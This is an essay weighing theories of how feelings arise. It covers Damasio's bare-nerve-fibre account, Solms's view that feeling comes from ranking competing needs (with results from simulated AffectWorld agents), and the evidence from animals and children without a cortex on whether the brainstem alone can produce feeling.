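Smell also casts doubt on the idea that bare fibres help produce feelings. The nerve that carries smell consists of bare, tightly packed fibres, and researchers think electrical coupling occurs there. Yet Damasio groups smell with vision and hearing, as a sense that can cause feelings without being one. A defender might reply that smells are unusually likely to be pleasant or disgusting, as we would expect if bare fibres were involved in affect. Touch is a better example for the defender, because well-insulated fibres carry its fine detail while slow, bare fibres carry the pleasantness of being stroked. These correlations deserve more study, but so far they show only that bare fibres often carry signals that end up as feelings. That could be because signals about how well things are going don't need fast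 fibres.

LeDoux describes the same loops without including feelings. A review of *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human* questions why he then treats animals with nervous systems as a separate realm of life, if nerves brought nothing as new as feeling. An easy answer is that nerves brought fast, coordinated movement of a large body. Damasio needs a fact about the loops that LeDoux's description can't accommodate. Closer contact between body and nerves isn't enough, because LeDoux could accept it and call it better regulation.

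### When the nerves are cut

If contact between nerves and organs produces feelings, people who lose some of that contact might lose some feelings. Surgeons once treated stomach ulcers by cutting the vagus nerve, and their patients generally still felt hungry afterwards. In the 1960s the psychologist George Hohmann interviewed 25 men with spinal cord injuries, and many said their anger and fear were weaker than before, especially those with injuries high on the cord. But later researchers mostly found that such patients' emotions were about as strong as before their injuries. People with pure autonomic failure, a disease that destroys nerves controlling the heart and blood vessels, also still have emotions, though perhaps slightly duller ones.

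These results count against any simple version of the theory in which a feeling of the stomach requires current signals from the stomach, but they don't refute Damasio. Singer and Damasio stress that the vagus is not the only route to the brain. A person with a severed vagus still has the spinal pathway and the brain regions exposed to the blood, and someone with a severed spinal cord still has the vagus. The real test would be a person who had lost every route, but such a person would probably not survive. In addition, Hohmann asked about emotions such as anger, whereas the theory is mainly about states such as hunger and thirst.

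Before he wrote about comingling, Damasio (2003) had already proposed, in *Feelings of emotion and the self*, that only some of the signals in the brain's body maps come from the actual body, and that the brain simulates the others internally. This explains how a feeling might survive the loss of a nerve. But if an animal can feel a simulated bodily state, then its body and nerves don't need to be fused at the moment of feeling. Perhaps it needs real contact between them earlier, to build the map that it later simulates. That would be a theory about how brains acquire the ability to feel, and the physiology of bare axons would then explain much less about any particular feeling.

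### Animals with no myelin at all

Octopuses, insects and most other invertebrates lack myelin, although some shrimps and worms have evolved similar wrappings. In an octopus, the fibres from the eyes are as bare as those from the gut. If bare fibres made signals felt, an octopus ought to feel its visual signals the way people feel hunger. If that seems wrong, the lack of myelin can't be what separates feeling from perceiving, at least in most animals.

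The earliest nervous systems had no myelin, and Singer and Damasio themselves think that fast digital signalling probably evolved from slower analogue signalling. So the earliest animals with nerves would have used bare fibres to sense both the outside world and their own bodies. The contrast between a feeling mind and a modern mind appeared only later, once some pathways were insulated. It can help explain how interoception and vision differ in a mammal, but it gives no reason to think that the first experience was of the body rather than of a shadow or a smell. To argue that feelings came first, Damasio has to rely on the other part of his theory, the fact that an animal's nerves are inside its body and the outside world is not.

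Damasio's statements leave it unclear whether invertebrates are conscious. *Homeostatic Feelings and the Emergence of Consciousness* offers the hypothesis for mammals. In a 2026 Nautilus interview, *Does Consciousness Require a Body?*, he was confident that mammals, birds and fish are conscious and thought most reptiles probably are. Asked for the simplest conscious creature, he declined to name one and said only that it would have a nervous system inside a body, which is true of an earthworm.

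### "Spontaneously conscious"

Singer and Damasio call homeostatic feelings "spontaneously conscious". They mean that an animal in pain knows of its pain directly, without a further process that detects the pain or broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. On this point they disagree with global workspace and higher-order theories.

The phrase can be understood in two ways. Singer and Damasio define feelings as conscious experiences, so it could mean only that every feeling is conscious by definition, which doesn't explain how the body produces one. It could also be a claim about physiology, that once the signals of body and nerve have mixed and entered a map, consciousness follows without anything else being needed. That would be a real discovery if it were true, but the fact that we don't feel our blood pressure seems to contradict it.

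Singer and Damasio's main argument for this is that feelings could not guide an animal's responses if the animal didn't know them. The Common Reader's *Maybe Consciousness Is Not That Hard*, an essay on Damasio's work, makes the same point by saying that people would starve or freeze. But plenty of useful regulation needs no feeling. Singer and Damasio have to show that *some* responses, perhaps flexible ones such as finding food in an unfamiliar place, are impossible without it, and Pober's objection to Veit applies to that claim too. Even if feeling were indispensable, that would explain why natural selection kept it, but not how contact between a nerve and a molecule gives rise to it.

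In The New York Review of Books, the philosopher John Searle called an earlier version of the theory circular. Damasio had proposed that a mind becomes conscious when the brain adds a self to it. Searle asked whether that self was already conscious. If it was, Damasio had assumed what he set out to explain, and if it wasn't, he had not said why adding it should make anything conscious. Searle also objected to the role of maps. He argued that a pattern needs something more before it counts as mental, because the image on the retina is a map of sorts and nobody experiences it as such.

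Damasio's more recent theory avoids part of this problem. It no longer starts with an unexplained self, because the self now grows out of feelings. But the same question applies to the comingled signal. If it is already a feeling, the mechanism begins with experience, and if it is only chemistry and voltage, Damasio still has to explain what turns it into a feeling. Lundh, a much more sympathetic reader, suggests that feeling might emerge from nerves and body chemistry as water emerges from hydrogen and oxygen. But chemists can explain why water is liquid at room temperature from the properties of its molecules, while nobody can yet explain why low blood sugar feels like anything from the properties of bare axons. Lundh also finds no clear account in the book of how an organism comes to recognise its experiences as its own, which homeostatic feelings were supposed to explain.

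Damasio replies that philosophers have posed the problem badly. David Chalmers's "hard problem" is to explain why physical processes in the brain should give rise to experience, and Damasio objects that the brain doesn't do it alone. He may well be right, but we can still ask why physical processes in the brain *and the body* should give rise to experience. Damasio concedes in the same book that it is "not so transparent" how molecules acting on receptors could account for the quality of a feeling. In *Consciousness begins with feeling, not thinking*, Damasio and Damasio likewise call their account a "candidate mechanism" and say that time will show whether it is correct.

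Part of Damasio's proposal could be tested without solving the hard problem. An experimenter might block the receptors along the length of vagal axons without changing the ordinary impulses, then ask volunteers whether their nausea or hunger had changed. If the feeling faded, that would suggest that signalling outside the synapse contributes to feeling as well as to bodily regulation. If nothing changed, Damasio could still be right that feelings need a body, but he would need another explanation of why they do.

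## Does regulation become felt when needs compete?

Damasio's theory doesn't explain why people feel hunger but not blood pressure. Solms thinks an animal feels a need when its reflexes can't deal with it and it takes priority over the animal's other needs. The feeling then guides the animal through a situation for which it has no ready-made response.

Solms and Friston (2018) put this theory into mathematical form in *How and Why Consciousness Arises*, using the neuroscientist Karl Friston's earlier ideas about how living things keep themselves in order. Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent statement of the theory in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, and are building a simulated creature on the same principles.

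### From reflex to feeling

A mammal that gets too hot sweats or pants. Solms regards such reflexes as predictions that natural selection has built in, such as the prediction that sweating will usually cool that kind of body. The animal doesn't need to feel anything for these reflexes to work.

But every reflex has a limit. *Consciousness as Precision Optimization* (Solms, Douglass and colleagues, 2022) describes someone in a hot kitchen who has to leave when sweating and panting are no longer enough. Solms's main example is a burning building, where ordinary breathing no longer works because the air contains too much carbon dioxide, and nobody is born knowing the way out. *Précis of The Hidden Spring* (Solms, 2021) argues that a trapped person can use air hunger as a guide, because it eases as they move toward better air and grows if they go the wrong way.

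Solms and colleagues compare this with a population of animals that have no feelings. When these animals' reflexes fail, they move more or less at random, and only those that happen to go the right way survive. An animal that feels suffocation can discover that it is going the wrong way in time to turn round.

A single unfelt signal would work just as well in this part of Solms's argument, as it would in Denton's account of thirst. The rest of Solms's argument depends on the animal having several needs.

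An animal can't act on all its needs at once. It can't eat while it sleeps, for example. It can't just add its needs up and reduce the total either. Suppose a person in the fire scores 8 out of 10 for overheating and 8 out of 10 for suffocation. If the brain tracked only a total need of 16 out of 20, the person could halve it by escaping the heat and still suffocate. The brain therefore has to keep track of which need each signal is about. Solms and colleagues compare this with height and weight, which differ in kind, whereas two weights differ only in quantity. They suggest that this difference in kind is why suffocation feels different from heat, and that the separateness of needs "might well be the evolutionary basis of qualia", the felt qualities of experience.

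Which need takes priority depends on the situation. Hunger may outweigh tiredness until the tiredness becomes severe. Someone in a long lecture may not notice a full bladder until the end, when they can do something about it, unless the need becomes too strong to ignore. A terrified person may wet themselves without thinking about it.

Solms concludes that the animal feels whichever need ranks highest, while the body keeps regulating the others by fixed routines. A brain almost certainly has to rank its needs, but ranking alone doesn't imply that the animal feels the highest one.

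### The midbrain triangle

Solms thinks the ranking happens mainly in the midbrain. On his account, all the body's error signals converge on the periaqueductal grey, a column of tissue about 14 millimetres long. Next to it are the superior colliculi, which contain a rough two-dimensional map of what matters in the animal's surroundings, and the midbrain locomotor region, which helps produce movement. Solms calls these three structures a "decision triangle" or "selection triangle". In a thirsty animal near a pool, the periaqueductal grey would register the thirst, the colliculi would locate the water, and the locomotor region would start the animal walking towards it.

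The idea comes from the neuroscientist Björn Merker, who proposed that the upper brainstem brings together motivation and the choice of target and action, so that an animal can act in real time (Merker, 2007). Solms adds that the need selected there is the one the animal feels. His evidence that the periaqueductal grey ranks needs is mostly that the signals meet there, but they would also have to meet in a centre that merely coordinated reflexes.

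The theory also offers a reason why nobody feels their blood pressure. The body adjusts it internally, and the person usually has nothing to decide. In the 2022 talk, Solms contrasted this kind of regulation with the burning building, where internal adjustments can't help and the person has to act on the outside world.

This answer is better than one based on the size of the disturbance, because it allows even a dangerous change to go unfelt if no choice depends on it. It also fits what happens when blood pressure falls too far for the reflex to correct: people feel faint and sit down. Lasting high blood pressure is harder to explain, because people usually don't feel it, even though the reflexes are failing to bring it down and rest or less salt might help. Solms could reply that the reflex gradually resets to maintain the higher pressure, so the brain registers no error. In that case, a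 need can be felt only if the brain detects it, however much danger the body is in.

### Free energy and precision

Solms calls what the animal experiences "felt uncertainty", taking the concept of uncertainty from Friston's mathematics. Friston treats the brain as a system that constantly predicts the signals it will receive. In this framework, free energy measures how badly the predictions fit the signals that arrive. The term comes from thermodynamics, but researchers here calculate it from probabilities.

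A human body in effect predicts a core temperature of about 37 degrees, so at 39 degrees its free energy is high. It has to act to cool itself, because a body that learned to expect 39 degrees instead would soon die.

Precision is the confidence that a system gives to a signal or prediction, and so the weight that signal has. What an animal sees deserves more precision by day than by night. For a single signal, Solms and Friston's simplified formula for free energy is:

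F = ½ (ω e² − log ω)

Here F is free energy, e is the prediction error (the difference between the signal and the prediction), and ω is the precision given to that error. A large error with high precision makes F large. The system can't keep F low by ignoring all its errors, because the "− log ω" term makes F rise as precision falls towards zero. For a given error, F is lowest when ω equals 1/e². A system with a constant error of 2 units should therefore settle on a precision of 0.25, and one with a constant error of half a unit should settle on a precision of 4.

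The system can reduce its free energy by acting to change the signal, revising the prediction, or adjusting the precision. Solms and Friston identify consciousness with the adjustment of precision. In their account, precision rises and the animal feels better when events seem likely to turn out as expected; otherwise, precision falls and the animal feels worse.

A suffocating person has good reason to trust the signal that carbon dioxide is high, but lacks confidence that what they are doing will bring it down. Solms treats trusting the signal and doubting the plan as two sides of one process, in which losing confidence in a plan means giving more weight to the errors it produces.

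The formula doesn't imply that anyone feels the adjustment. Solms and Friston accept that an organism or machine could have its precisions set so that it responds to errors automatically, and that large parts of the human nervous system work this way. They associate feeling with precision that changes as circumstances do. But a car's navigation system also changes the precision it assigns to satellite signals when it relies on them less in a tunnel. Solms would say that the car has no needs of its own. That may be true, but then having needs, rather than changing precision, would distinguish systems that feel from those that don't.

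### Scoring a plan before acting on it

Free energy concerns the signals that a system is receiving now. To choose between plans, the system has to estimate how each would turn out, and the score it gives each plan is called expected free energy. The formula that Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, use for a simulated agent can be written like this:

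G(π) = KL[Q(o | π) ‖ Pref(o)] + Σₛ Q(s | π) · H[P(o | s)]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **π** is a plan, such as "two steps left, then drink". **G(π)** is its expected free energy, and a lower score is better.
- **o** is an observation, such as a thirst reading of 4. **s** is a state that the agent can't observe directly, such as how much water its body really contains.
- **Q(o | π)** is the probability that the agent gives to each observation if it follows the plan. **Q(s | π)** is the same for each hidden state.
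- **Pref(o)** describes the observations that the agent "prefers", also as probabilities. The word is technical, and an agent can have preferences in this sense without wanting anything.
- **KL[… ‖ …]**, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. For each observation, multiply Q(o | π) by the logarithm of Q(o | π) ÷ Pref(o), then add up the results. The total is zero if the two sets of probabilities match. This half of the formula is the plan's "risk".
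- **P(o | s)** is the probability of each observation when the body is in state s. **H**, the entropy, measures how spread out those probabilities are, and is zero for a sensor that is never wrong.
- **Σₛ** means "add up over all the states", weighting each by how likely it is under the plan. This half of the formula is the plan's "ambiguity".

Suppose an agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to the reading "enough water" and 0.1 to "short of water". A plan that passes a pool and gives those readings probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has a risk of 0.04, while a plan that leads away from the pool and gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 has a risk of 1.03. The ambiguity term favours plans that leave the agent surer of its condition. With six possible readings, a sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time has an entropy of 0.49, compared with 1.21 for one that is right 65 per cent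 of the time.

### Precision for the most urgent need

In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (August 2026), Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, including Solms, tested whether ranking needs helps such an agent survive. The agent lives in AffectWorld, a grid of 36 squares, two with food and two with water. Hunger and thirst grow at every step and kill the agent if they reach their limit. A third need, suffocation, grows while the agent is on water and eases elsewhere, but can't kill it. A fourth internal channel never changes and serves as a control.

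The agent senses its body only through four channels, each of which gives a reading from 0 to 5 that is sometimes wrong. Precision in this simulation is the probability that a reading is right, and the agent has a precision budget of 2.60 to divide among the channels. One version of the agent divides it evenly, giving each channel 0.65. Another works out at each step which need is probably the most urgent and gives that need's channel 0.90, which leaves about 0.567 for each of the others.

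A trial counted as a success if the agent was still alive after 60 steps. Over 11 layouts, with 32 runs of 100 trials on each, the agent that moved its precision to the most urgent need had a survival rate of 0.414, compared with 0.199 for the agent that spread its precision evenly. Even a planner given the true rules of the world reached only about 0.66.

A reversed control gave the extra precision to the *least* urgent need. It did worse than the even split, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.108 to 0.181, so uneven precision alone did not help. The reversed agent died more often than the even agent, even though it learned to interpret its hunger signal better.

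Other tests bear more directly on Solms's argument about context. On easy layouts, where hunger was the main problem, an agent that always attended to hunger did as well as one that kept re-ranking its needs. When food and water took turns as the more pressing need, re-ranking was ahead by 23.5 percentage points, as Solms would predict. The advantage shrank, however, as Grimbly and colleagues made the world less reliable by raising the chance that food would turn into poison when the agent stepped on to it. At a 2 per cent chance, the lowest they tried, survival was 0.557 with ranking and 0.222 without. At 10 per cent it was 0.084 and 0.043. Ranking helps an agent recognise when it needs food, but presumably does not help it judge which food is safe.

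The experiment is a less direct test of "felt uncertainty" than it may seem. According to the supplement, the planner compared predicted readings with preferred ones but did not reward plans for learning more about the body, so the agent never acted to reduce its uncertainty. The setting that controls how firmly the agent commits to its best plan also stayed fixed. Solms ties feeling to changing confidence in one's plans, whereas this experiment changed the precision of signals from the body.

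That precision affected planning as well as perception. When the planner had to treat every channel as equally reliable, survival fell by 20 percentage points, which removed about half the benefit.

### Two ways to deal with thirst

An agent might also deal with thirst by giving water a higher value. In October 2026, Grimbly and colleagues compared raising water's value with adding precision in a harsher version of AffectWorld, which has one food square and one water square. The agent can die of hunger, thirst or lack of oxygen. Drinking puts it under water, which relieves thirst but uses up oxygen. The planner used the full formula for expected free energy. The test again used 11 layouts, with eight runs on each.

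| Agent | Precision of the three body signals | Preference for food and water | Share of 120 steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.65 each | Fixed | 0.56 |
| Precision only | 0.90 for the most urgent, 0.525 for the others | Fixed | 0.83 |
| Preferences only | 0.65 each | Rises with hunger and thirst | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.90 for the most urgent, 0.525 for the others | Rises with hunger and thirst | 0.94 |

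These figures measure how far through an episode the agent got, so they aren't comparable with the August survival rates. The gain from preferences alone is uncertain, with a confidence interval that runs from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.27. It may have been smaller partly because no square supplies oxygen. The agent can value food and water more, but it can only restore oxygen by leaving the water and waiting.

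In these first results, changed preferences seemed to help on layouts where the baseline agent performed poorly and to hurt where it performed adequately. Grimbly and colleagues tested that pattern on 72 new layouts, and it didn't hold. On the 24 hardest, changed preferences made a difference of −0.008, with an interval from −0.025 to +0.016. The largest gains came on the easiest layouts.

However, the sorting by difficulty was crude. In the trial runs used for sorting, the baseline agent scored the same on 51 of the 72 layouts, surviving about 10 of 120 steps. That is roughly how long it lasts if it never eats or drinks, so many of these layouts may have been hopeless whatever the agent preferred. Across all 72, extra precision and changed preferences each improved survival on average, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects.

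Extra precision reduced the agent's uncertainty about its needs, while changed preferences kept its most endangered need further from the lethal limit. In the main experiment, extra precision also made the body's readings more accurate. A variant tested on six layouts was closer to what Solms means by precision, because the agent gave the urgent signal more weight without the signal becoming more accurate. Survival still rose by 0.33.

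Together the simulations make a good case that ranking needs helps an agent survive, and that an agent can rank them by at least two mechanisms. This complicates Solms's view, which ties feeling to precision. If an animal could rank its needs by changing its preferences alone, ranking them well would not show that it was using the mechanism he identifies with feeling. Neither simulation measured feeling, and whether such an agent could feel anything is a separate question.

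In both AffectWorld studies, the experimenters wrote the ranking rule by hand. Timmer (2024), in *Affective Active Inference and Precision Estimation*, had already built a simpler creature that estimated precision from its own prediction errors, as in Solms and Friston's equations. It balanced food against temperature, and its priorities shifted when the two conflicted or when noise made one of its senses less reliable. Timmer takes this as support for Solms's account of affect. The experiment supports the claim that changing precision can rank needs, but it does not show whether an animal feels the result.

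### Is competition what makes the difference?

A person who holds their breath in a quiet room may have no other pressing need, yet the air hunger becomes overwhelming. Solms could answer that other needs are always present in the background and that air hunger has taken priority over them. But if a need can take priority over others that aren't pressing, competition does little to explain why it is felt. Solms and colleagues seem to accept this. They write that an agent may already feel something when it has merely drifted from its preferred state and has to infer its condition under uncertainty. On that view, uncertainty has to explain why there is feeling at all, while having several needs explains why there are different kinds of feeling.

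Uncertainty doesn't fit every case either. A thirsty person holding a glass of water knows what is wrong and how to fix it, but still feels thirsty until they drink. Solms could say that uncertainty, in his technical sense, remains until the body or brain registers the correction. But if any uncorrected error counts as uncertainty, small errors in blood pressure should count too.

People also feel needs they aren't acting on. Someone who is fasting feels hungry and decides not to eat, and a hiker can be cold, thirsty and tired at once. Solms says only that an organism can't feel *all* its needs at the same time, so he can allow for it feeling several. But then an animal can feel a need that isn't controlling what it does, and the bottleneck in action no longer explains which needs it feels.

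Computers also rank competing demands, but few people would take this as a sign of feeling. An operating system has many programs waiting for one processor, and its scheduler selects which runs next. The scheduler has to track different demands separately, since spare memory is no use to a program waiting for the printer.

Solms can point to real differences between an animal and a scheduler. In his theory, a feeling creature has a "Markov blanket", a boundary that separates it from everything else, so it can know the outside world only through its effects on that boundary. For the brain, the rest of the body is outside too, so an animal has to infer its own needs and may get them wrong, while a scheduler can read its list of tasks. The animal's survival is also at stake in a way that the scheduler's is not. These distinctions are sensible, but they use the boundary and the threat to survival,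 rather than competition between needs, to explain why regulation is felt. Solms and Friston add that not every system with such a boundary has feelings. Even a single cell has a boundary and faces conflicting signals.

Another difficulty is that the agent ultimately reduces everything to a single score, G, for each plan and favours the plan with the lowest. Solms and colleagues reply in a footnote that an agent needs a single criterion for choosing, but that it calculates the score from a model that keeps the needs distinct and ensures that the agent meets each one.

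That reply is correct, but the argument from the fire rules out only a simple sum. If we square each score before adding, escaping the heat while still suffocating gives 0² + 8² = 64, and halving both problems gives 4² + 4² = 32. The lower total favours dealing with both, whereas a simple sum gives 8 either way. An agent can therefore protect several needs using a single total, provided that large shortfalls raise it steeply enough. The August planner also added up scores from the separate channels, using logarithms that can make an extreme shortfall count for much more than a mild one. To find the most urgent need, the agent put hunger, thirst and suffocation on the same scale from 0 to 1.

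This result poses a problem for two theories. Veit thinks feeling began because animals needed a common scale for their needs, and Solms thinks it began because they needed to keep those needs apart. The AffectWorld agents do both with ordinary arithmetic. They need labels to tell hunger from thirst, but a label doesn't have to be a felt quality, just as a car's dashboard can keep fuel and oil temperature apart with two dials.

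Solms has a general answer to objections like these. He and Friston concede that an unfelt mechanism could conceivably do the same job, but say that any biological function could conceivably be performed in another way. An animal can get about without legs, for example, and people have legs because legs worked well for their ancestors. This is a fair point about evolution, since natural selection may have used feeling even if something else would have served. But the critics question whether feeling ranks an animal's needs, and we can't watch it do so as we can watch people walk with their legs.

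Solms and colleagues also argue that a full description of the mechanism leaves nothing out. On their account, a need that has priority is bad for the animal, though not for the universe, differs in kind from other needs, and stands out from them. They say that a feeling *just is* a state with these three properties, and that they are using these terms in their "most deflationary sense". But in that sense, drought is bad for an oak, height differs in kind from weight, and an urgent email stands out in an inbox. It isn't clear why combining the three properties should produce an experience.

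Solms and colleagues also make an argument about a "zombie", a creature that acts without feeling anything. In their example, a place where an animal once found food now has only something like cocaine, which gives the same signals but no nourishment. They argue that a zombie with no felt uncertainty would detect the lack of nutrition and stop going there. But a creature can be uncertain without *feeling* uncertain. The AffectWorld agents store their uncertainty as a set of probabilities, and they too can be wrong about what their bodies need. Solms and colleagues allow that a zombie with a faulty sensor would keep going back, though they expect it would soon run out of fuel.

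Their comparison between pleasure and colour is more persuasive. Someone whose experiences of red and green had always been swapped might behave just like everyone else, but someone whose pleasure and pain were swapped would seek out injury and avoid food, and would probably not live long. What a feeling is like therefore seems much more closely tied to what it does than the look of a colour is. Solms and colleagues concede in a footnote that this shows only what an affect must be like if it is conscious. The comparison could help explain why suffocation feels bad instead of good, but not why it feels like anything.

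## Can the brainstem produce feeling without the cortex?

If the midbrain determines which need an animal feels, as Solms thinks, an animal should be able to feel thirst or fear without a cerebral cortex. Panksepp also placed the beginnings of feeling below the cortex. But Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021), in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, describe the opposite view, that people need a cortex to experience anything, as the consensus in neuroscience.

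The evidence comes from animals that have lost the cortex, children born with little of it, people with small brainstem injuries, and experiments that electrically stimulate deep brain regions. Most of it tests all the structures below the cortex together, and only a few cases test the brainstem alone. Removing the cortex spares the hypothalamus and usually much of the thalamus and the basal ganglia, large clusters of cells deep in the hemispheres. The brainstem strictly ends at the top of the midbrain, but Merker's "upper brainstem" also includes the hypothalamus and part of the thalamus.

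### Animals without a cortex

Rats cope well after surgeons remove the cortex. Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, writes that a casual observer would notice nothing wrong with them in an ordinary cage, though an expert could tell from their posture and movements. They climb, swim, groom, eat, play and defend themselves. They can mate with normal partners, and females that lost the cortex soon after birth can raise pups. On several learning tests they do as well as intact rats. Cats that lost the cortex in infancy find their way by sight and touch, and can solve a maze that requires them to tell two visual patterns apart.

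*A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness* (Coppola, 2023) reports that rats without a cortex hoard less well and fail the more complex learning tests, and that the social behaviour of cats without a cortex grows more abnormal with time. Animals that lost the cortex as adults still show fear, anger and curiosity, and some seek human company, but most observers report that signs of joy disappear. These reports are a problem for the view that the brainstem produces pleasure as readily as distress, but they are hard to reconcile with the rats' nearly normal play.

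There is little evidence from other primates. In 1914 Karplus and Kreidl removed monkeys' hemispheres in two operations, and seven of the monkeys lived for more than a day after the second. Only one substantially recovered. Coppola describes a monkey that moved all around its cage, slept and woke, and made calls much like a healthy monkey's. But its face showed almost no expression, and it could not feed itself. Karplus and Kreidl sometimes found small remnants of cortex at autopsy.

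The obvious objection is that an animal can look emotional without feeling the emotion. Cats that have lost all of the brain in front of the hypothalamus can still hiss, claw and bristle as if furious. Physiologists in the 1920s called this "sham rage" because they doubted that the cat felt angry. Key and colleagues cite the nineteenth-century physiologist Eduard Pflüger, who watched headless frogs make restless movements and concluded that they were uncomfortable. Few people now think a frog's spinal cord feels discomfort, so movements that look purposeful are not enough to show that an animal feels something.

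A rat that raises a litter behaves much more flexibly than a headless frog. It has to find the pups, keep them together and respond to changes in their condition, using several senses. This makes feeling more plausible in the rat. But according to most theories of consciousness, the parts of the brain it is using are unconscious, and someone who already accepts this will conclude instead that an animal can do this much unconsciously.

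### Children born with almost no cortex

In hydranencephaly, a fetus loses most or all of its cerebral hemispheres, often because of a stroke, and fluid fills the space inside a normally shaped skull. *Hydranencephaly*, a medical review, gives a rate of about 1 in 5,000 continuing pregnancies. The midbrain, thalamus and basal ganglia usually survive, along with varying remnants of cortex. Doctors have often assumed that the children are in a vegetative state, awake but unaware.

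*Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children* (1999), by the neurologist Alan Shewmon and two colleagues, described four children whose neurologists had predicted a permanent vegetative state, but whose carers had raised them much like other children. According to Coppola's summary, the children played with toys and told them apart, preferred some music to other music, and were anxious around strangers. Shewmon's team argued that the prognosis could be self-fulfilling, because a child whom everyone believes to be unaware gets little stimulation. All four children had some remaining cortex, and four successful cases can't show how common such abilities are.

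Merker joined an internet group for parents of these children in 2003. He read more than 26,000 of their messages and saved about 1,200 with informative observations. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families and filmed four hours of video. Their children, who were between ten months and five years old, turned towards sounds, smiled and laughed, and cried or arched their backs when they disliked something. A familiar adult could lead a child from smiling to giggling to great excitement. Some children kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise, or pressed switches that turned on a favourite toy.

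Merker was looking for signs of awareness, and he picked out the messages that seemed informative. *Consciousness without cortex* (Aleman and Merker, 2014) later reported a systematic online survey of 108 caregivers, with about 90 answering a typical question.

| Question | Answered yes |
|---|---|
| Does your child feel pain? | 96% |
| Can your child hear? | 93% |
| Does your child know you and your immediate family? | 91% |
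| Does your child smile? | 89% |
| Is your child aware of his or her surroundings? | 81% |
| Can your child see? | 31%, and another 39% said "sometimes" |
| Can your child make choices? | 27% |
| Does your child reach for objects? | 26% |
| Have you ever seen your child turn to, touch or rub a part that hurt? | 9% |

The caregivers were volunteers from support groups, and the survey did not record how much cortex each child had. Aleman and Merker argue that wishful thinking did not produce the answers, because parents often said no where a hopeful parent could easily have said yes. For example, most said their child did not give hugs or kisses. This is good evidence that the caregivers observed carefully, but weaker evidence that the children had feelings, because even a careful observer has to infer pain from crying.

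Nearly all the caregivers thought their child felt pain, yet hardly any had seen the child attend to the place that hurt. A supporter of the affect-first view could say that these children feel bad without perceiving where they are hurt, which is roughly what Solms would expect of a brainstem on its own. A sceptic could say that the children cry by reflex when injured and feel no pain. A third possibility is that the children know where it hurts but can't reach the place, since most have severe movement disorders and many see poorly.

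Merker gives special weight to absence seizures, brief spells in which a person stares blankly and stops responding. In other people these seizures interrupt consciousness. In the survey, 60 per cent of caregivers said their child had blank spells, and most found it easy to tell when the child was "back". Aleman and Merker conclude that the child must be returning to consciousness. But a seizure could also interrupt a child's *unfelt* responses, and caregivers would see the same blank stare and recovery. Aleman and Merker also note that nobody had yet studied these spells physiologically in such children.

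### Spare tissue, rewiring and reflexes

Key and colleagues suspect that the cortex remaining in children with hydranencephaly accounts for what they can do. Merker replies that this tissue is often scarred or cut off from the thalamus, and that its location doesn't match the children's abilities. Hydranencephaly often spares part of the visual cortex at the back of the head but almost never the auditory cortex. If the spared tissue were responsible, the children should see better than they hear, but they hear better than they see. This fits the condition of their lower pathways, since the auditory ones are intact while the optic nerve is often damaged.

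That reply is strong for hearing, but it doesn't settle the matter for feeling. The surviving tissue can include cortex along the midline, towards the front of the brain. The cingulate cortex also runs along the midline, and in Denton's scans its activity tracked people's thirst. A remnant of it might matter more for a child's moods than for hearing.

Children with no cortex at all would avoid this problem. Coppola found a report of a three-year-old girl whose scans showed none. Clinicians who had seen her told Coppola that she was not in a vegetative state and that she "definitely felt emotions". She recognised her mother's voice, laughed and cried. Merker cites a more extreme case from 1926, in which the neurologist Eduard Gamper documented a girl with no nerve tissue above the thalamus and no working thalamus. She could still smile. Gamper's case is one of the few that test the brainstem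 in the strict sense, but smiling is much less than Shewmon's children could do.

Another objection is that a brain that develops without a cortex may reorganise itself, so that lower regions take on jobs the cortex would normally do. Merker sees no need to suppose this, because the children do roughly what animals without a cortex do. The best evidence for his view comes from animals operated on as adults. Coppola reports that rats and cats have surprisingly similar deficits whether they lose the cortex at birth or in adulthood, although those operated on early do better at some things, such as caring for young.

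Evidence from human adults gives Merker's view less support. Massive damage to the cortex on both sides typically leaves an adult in a vegetative state. Merker attributes this to the damage also disrupting brainstem circuits that had come to rely on signals from the cortex. Coppola adds that the cause is usually a poison or a metabolic failure, which would probably harm deeper regions too. Both explanations are reasonable, but Merker's allows that an adult's brainstem may be unable to support experience once it has lost its cortex. Adults who have lost the insula on both sides can still describe themselves and their feelings, as in a case that Solms and Panksepp cite, but they keep most of the rest of the cortex. So even if the children have feelings, a typical adult's feelings might depend on the cortex.

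The most important objection is that the children's expressions might be reflexes without feeling. Key and colleagues point out that many responses to stimuli persist in children who lack even a midbrain, and in ordinary adults under ether. Merker can answer that people under ether can't recognise a voice, learn what a switch does or enjoy a game that builds up over several minutes. The children do these things, so their behaviour is more than a set of fixed reflexes.

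But Solms can't make full use of that answer. He argues elsewhere that people can perceive and learn without being conscious of it, and that this is why vision was a poor place to start looking for consciousness. If so, recognising a voice or learning to use a switch does not show that a child is conscious. *Residual visual function after loss of both cerebral hemispheres in infancy* (2007) found that two of five children without hemispheres could fix their eyes steadily on a target, but that would not show consciousness either. Only the smiles and cries remain as evidence, and those are the responses most likely to be reflexes. Solms thinks emotional expression is different because a feeling, unlike a perception, has to be felt. Feelings are felt by definition, but that doesn't show whether a particular cry expresses one.

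The Philosophy of Brains blog post *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* proposes a test that doesn't rely on emotional behaviour. If the sleep of children without a cortex has distinct phases, like the REM and non-REM sleep of other people, that would be some evidence that they have experiences. But centres in the brainstem help to produce REM sleep, so finding it in these children would show that those centres work, which most people on both sides of the debate would expect anyway.

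### Small injuries that cause coma

Damage low in the brain can have much more drastic effects than the loss of large areas of cortex. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper operated on about 750 people with epilepsy, using local anaesthetic so that the patients could talk. According to Merker, they removed large pieces of cortex while the patients kept talking, with no break in consciousness. They never removed the whole cortex, so the operations show only that no single large piece they removed was essential to consciousness.

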